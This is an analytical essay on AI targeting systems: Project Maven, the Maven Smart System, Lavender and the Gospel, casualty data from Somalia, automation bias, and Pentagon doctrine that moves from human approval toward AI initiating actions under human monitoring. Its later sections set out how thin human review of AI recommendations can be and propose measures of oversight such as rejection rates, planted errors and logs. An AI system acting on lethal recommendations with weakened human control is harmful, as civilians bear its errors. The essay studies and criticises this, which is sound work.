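Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, develops computer-vision models to find objects in drone and satellite images. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, is the platform on which soldiers see those detections and act on them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform in detail. Centcom's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson, a journalist who published a book about the project in 2026. Such sources can include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents.

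The models draw a yellow box around each potential target in a live video feed. A user can select a box to see which aircraft or other units could strike that target, ranked by an algorithm and compared by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result, all in the same program. A Pentagon official said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

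Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are now used in this work too. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and suggest courses of action. A summary of thousands of detections is harder to check than a single detection. An analyst can check one detection by comparing the yellow box with the picture inside it, but to check the summary would have to go back through all the detections behind it.

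Human analysts remain responsible for confirming the labels, which CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. CSIS also claims that the platform can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but it reports measurements only of speed.

Confirming that a label is correct also doesn't establish who would be hit. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a man in the vehicle, Barakat, who said that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven may still have been correct in detecting a vehicle,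 but somebody had to work out who was in it.

### Where the figures about Maven come from

The most widely repeated claim is that 20 people with Maven can do work that once took 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform. Probasco wrote that the corps, with roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff behind it.

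The corps did this in exercises that progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco studied how the army built the software, and she gives no error rates for either cell. Kahn and colleagues cite her for the claim that the time needed to target accurately fell a hundredfold, but they seem to have misread the staffing ratio as a ratio of times.

Probasco also reports that army leaders want to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions either to choose or to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work and only one looked at each target, each person would have 72 seconds per target. If two people had to agree on each target, each would have 36 seconds per target.

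The accuracy figures are older and vaguer. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. Bloomberg reported both figures in early 2024, about two years before the Iran war, and Livingstone was still giving the 60% figure in March 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an article in The Intercept, Manson's book gives much lower figures for the first generation of models, which were right less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes less than 10%.

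Without a false-alarm rate, the comparison doesn't show that people are better at the task. Suppose the two figures are hit rates, the shares of real objects that the analysts and Maven each found. If the analysts raised false alarms 20% of the time, their sensitivity was 1.8. Maven's would be only 1.1 with the same false-alarm rate, but 2.6 if it raised false alarms just 1% of the time. In the second case, Maven would be better than the analysts at telling real objects from false ones, but would use a stricter threshold for reporting them.

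Livingstone, citing the Washington Post, reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit on the first day in Iran. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System but doesn't explain the comparison. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each target because many people can review targets at once and planners can compile much of a first-day list in advance.

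*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, goes further and claims that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. It cites a Reuters report. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target, or only that staff looked at its map.

### Lavender and the Gospel

In Gaza, Israel has used the Gospel, which recommends buildings as targets, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024, the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians. According to the report, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army had reportedly approved wide use of the list after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found about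 90% of them correct.

One person spending 20 seconds on each name and working 40 hours a week could review all 37,000 in about five weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking a target's sex would not reveal that the system had confused a man with somebody else.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

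Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a later article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that Israel's use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. But both could be true, because a commander who accepts a one-in-ten error rate may also decide that 20 seconds is long enough for a review.

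The confidence level matters a great deal when most of the population is civilian. Suppose a system scores a million adults, 30,000 of whom are militants (these figures are invented).

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of militants marked | 60% | 80% |
| Share of civilians marked | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Militants on the list | 18,000 | 24,000 |
| Civilians on the list | 970 | 4,850 |
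| Share of the list that is wrong | 5% | 17% |

If a commander lowers the threshold for inclusion, the list gains 6,000 militants but also contains five times as many civilians. Reviewers who see only a name can't tell that the threshold has changed, so they may keep trusting the list even though the names on it are now three times as likely to be wrong.

A manual check of a few hundred names can measure the error rate fairly well. If 10% of 300 names are wrong, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. But the result holds only for the threshold in use at the time, and the checkers may miss mistakes if they rely on the same intelligence data that the machine used.

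### When accepting the machine's answer is the rule

Reviewers can show automation bias only when they have a choice. Suppose a commander orders reviewers to approve every name above a certain score unless the target is a woman. A reviewer who approves 98 names out of 100 may be following that order while completely distrusting the machine. To find automation bias, an investigator would need cases in which reviewers were free to reject a name, had evidence against it and approved it anyway.

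The commander's decision needs a separate explanation. The commander may have believed that the list was more accurate than it was, which is over-reliance at a higher level. Or the commander may have known the error rate and accepted it. In the theory of ideal use, this second commander has judged the probabilities correctly but treated killing the wrong person as a minor harm.

The remedies differ as well. Teaching reviewers to question the machine could reduce automation bias, but it would do little for reviewers who have no authority to act on their doubts. If a rule denies them that authority, only the person who wrote the rule can change the outcome, by raising the threshold, requiring a second source of intelligence or allowing more time. Kahn and colleagues attribute most of the danger of these systems to human error, except where standard procedures tell operators to carry out a recommendation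 without thinking critically about it.

The distinction also affects how to interpret experiments. The West Point cadets were free to reject every recommendation, so their low rate of following wrong advice doesn't show how they would behave under orders to approve most of a list. An army can have careful reviewers and a lax rule, or careless reviewers and a strict one, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

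### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, published an attempt to see what happened to civilians when Maven was introduced. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines Somalia, where American forces had fought the armed group al-Shabaab for years. The Pentagon had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. According to Manson, it introduced the system at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years up to that date with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny gives the results, from which the last column and third row of the table are calculated.

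| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in the number of strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for the other 19.

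Even that remainder is uncertain. The published proportions imply that about 9 strikes harmed civilians in the first period and at least 31 in the second. With numbers this small, chance would produce a gap of that size in the proportions about a quarter of the time. Deaths per harmful strike did not rise, staying between two and three in both periods.

Maven could have caused the additional strikes, since its purpose includes finding more targets faster, but so could a rule change at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the Pentagon let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The period before Maven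 therefore includes about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones, while the later period falls entirely under the new rules. Comparing only those nine months with the later period would be fairer, but it would leave even fewer strikes to count.

What happened later also points to policy. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term and only 51 in the four years of Joe Biden's presidency, although the American military was expanding its use of Maven in those years. After Trump returned, there were 132 in 2025 alone, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). The number of strikes has followed changes of president much more closely than the spread of the software. (A large local offensive against the Islamic State also explains part of the 2025 figure.)

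Changes in reporting are harder to assess. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, and a busier air campaign may attract more press attention, which would raise the count even if strikes were no more harmful. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad inclusion criteria can attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Narrow criteria could miss covert American strikes. These problems make the comparison less reliable, but they don't explain the rise, because nobody has shown that either grew worse in December 2017.

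Official counts of civilian deaths can be far lower than independent estimates. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimated that American actions had killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while US forces had confirmed five deaths. In 2018 the US military's Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia and judged two of them credible, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019). The same article suggested that the command might be counting all men of military age as combatants, which would leave civilian men of that age out of its civilian total.

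The article in The Intercept acknowledges that the rules changed, and says it is almost impossible to determine AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. It concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and the Somali figures are consistent with that. The figures can't show that Maven increased harm, though a reader might infer this from the headline. They also don't rule out that more civilians would have died in 153 strikes without Maven.

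A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Bot Mutiny article includes no figures from the spokesperson and no response from the Pentagon.

### What policy asks of human judgement

Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The directive deals with weapons, whereas Maven passes targets to people who then order an attack. A military can therefore comply with the directive while giving those people very little time. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points to a further gap, the lack of an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

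The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support more directly. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues report that it calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, judge its output in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. A draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 similarly calls for measures to detect and correct automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and a state could provide the training it calls for but still give reviewers only 20 seconds to check a target.

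The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on the document, which describes a move from systems in which a human starts an action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, the doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

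Moving from approval to monitoring changes what happens when reviewers run out of time. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers can check only 400 before the deadline, including 40 of the wrong ones. In either case, they catch 60% of the wrong targets they check. If every strike needs approval, 16 wrong targets get through and the 600 unchecked nominations wait. If strikes go ahead unless somebody objects, the 60 wrong targets among the unchecked nominations also get through, for a total of 76.

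A presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon until early September to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). By November, countries at a UN conference were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the proposed definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which would exclude Maven.

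Suppliers can also set limits on how the military uses their products. Anthropic, whose language model Claude has run inside the Maven Smart System, refused in 2026 to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court, as CSIS recounts. Because those terms concerned weapons that act without a person, they would also have left the quality of human review to the military.

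### How to measure whether review works

Four kinds of data would show much more about reviewers than a promise that a human is in the loop. Very little of this data appears to be public.

| Measure | What it could reveal | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Whether reviewers ever turn targets down | No official figure for Maven, Lavender or the Gospel |
| Time per target | Whether reviewers have a chance to check | About 20 seconds for Lavender, from unnamed officers whose account the military disputes |
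| Planted errors | What share of wrong targets reviewers catch | Laboratory results only |
| Outcomes after strikes | How many approved targets were wrong | Casualty counts, rarely linked to the use of AI |

The rejection rate is the easiest measure of review to collect and to misread. The imaginary reviewer in the earlier calculation rejected 105 of 1,000 nominations, and 60 of those 105 were wrong. A reviewer who rejected 105 at random would have the same rejection rate but catch only about 10 wrong ones. A rate close to zero is more informative, but only if the list is known to contain errors.

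Time per target can show that a review was too short to be meaningful, but it can't show that a longer review was good. The average can also mislead. If reviewers spend two seconds on each of 95 targets and ten minutes on each of the other five, the average is about 32 seconds, even though no review took close to that long. To show how carefully targets were reviewed, a military would have to publish the spread of review times and say what information reviewers opened.

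Planting errors in a target list would directly measure how often reviewers catch them. Airports test security staff in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A headquarters could add fictitious targets to the list, with a safeguard to remove them before anybody assigned a weapon. Fifty fictitious targets would be enough to estimate a 60% catch rate to within about 14 percentage points. The method would also give reviewers regular practice at finding mistakes. This practice may matter more as the software improves, because earlier research noted by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

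Planners could take some examples from past investigations, including cases in which every database contained the same error, because random errors would not test for the mistakes that reviewers and software both make.

Outcome data would test the whole process, but collecting them requires someone to find out after a strike who had been in the building, even if nobody has complained. Africa Command, however, no longer includes casualty assessments in its announcements of strikes in Somalia, according to Long War Journal. Oladipo reports that the command described the pause as temporary.

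If the military keeps no record of how it chose a target, it may be impossible to tell whether AI was involved, even when a death is confirmed. In February 2024 American aircraft struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Centcom's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify targets, which Airwars calls the first public statement of this kind about individual American strikes. The military later accepted that it had probably killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that the military could not say whether it had used AI in that strike.

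Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* raises the possibility that the United States does not record the use of AI in individual strikes. A useful log would show whether software proposed the target and with what level of confidence, what the reviewer looked at and for how long, whether the reviewer approved the target, and what investigators found afterwards. It would have to cover rejected targets as well as strikes. The military could publish totals while keeping the details secret.
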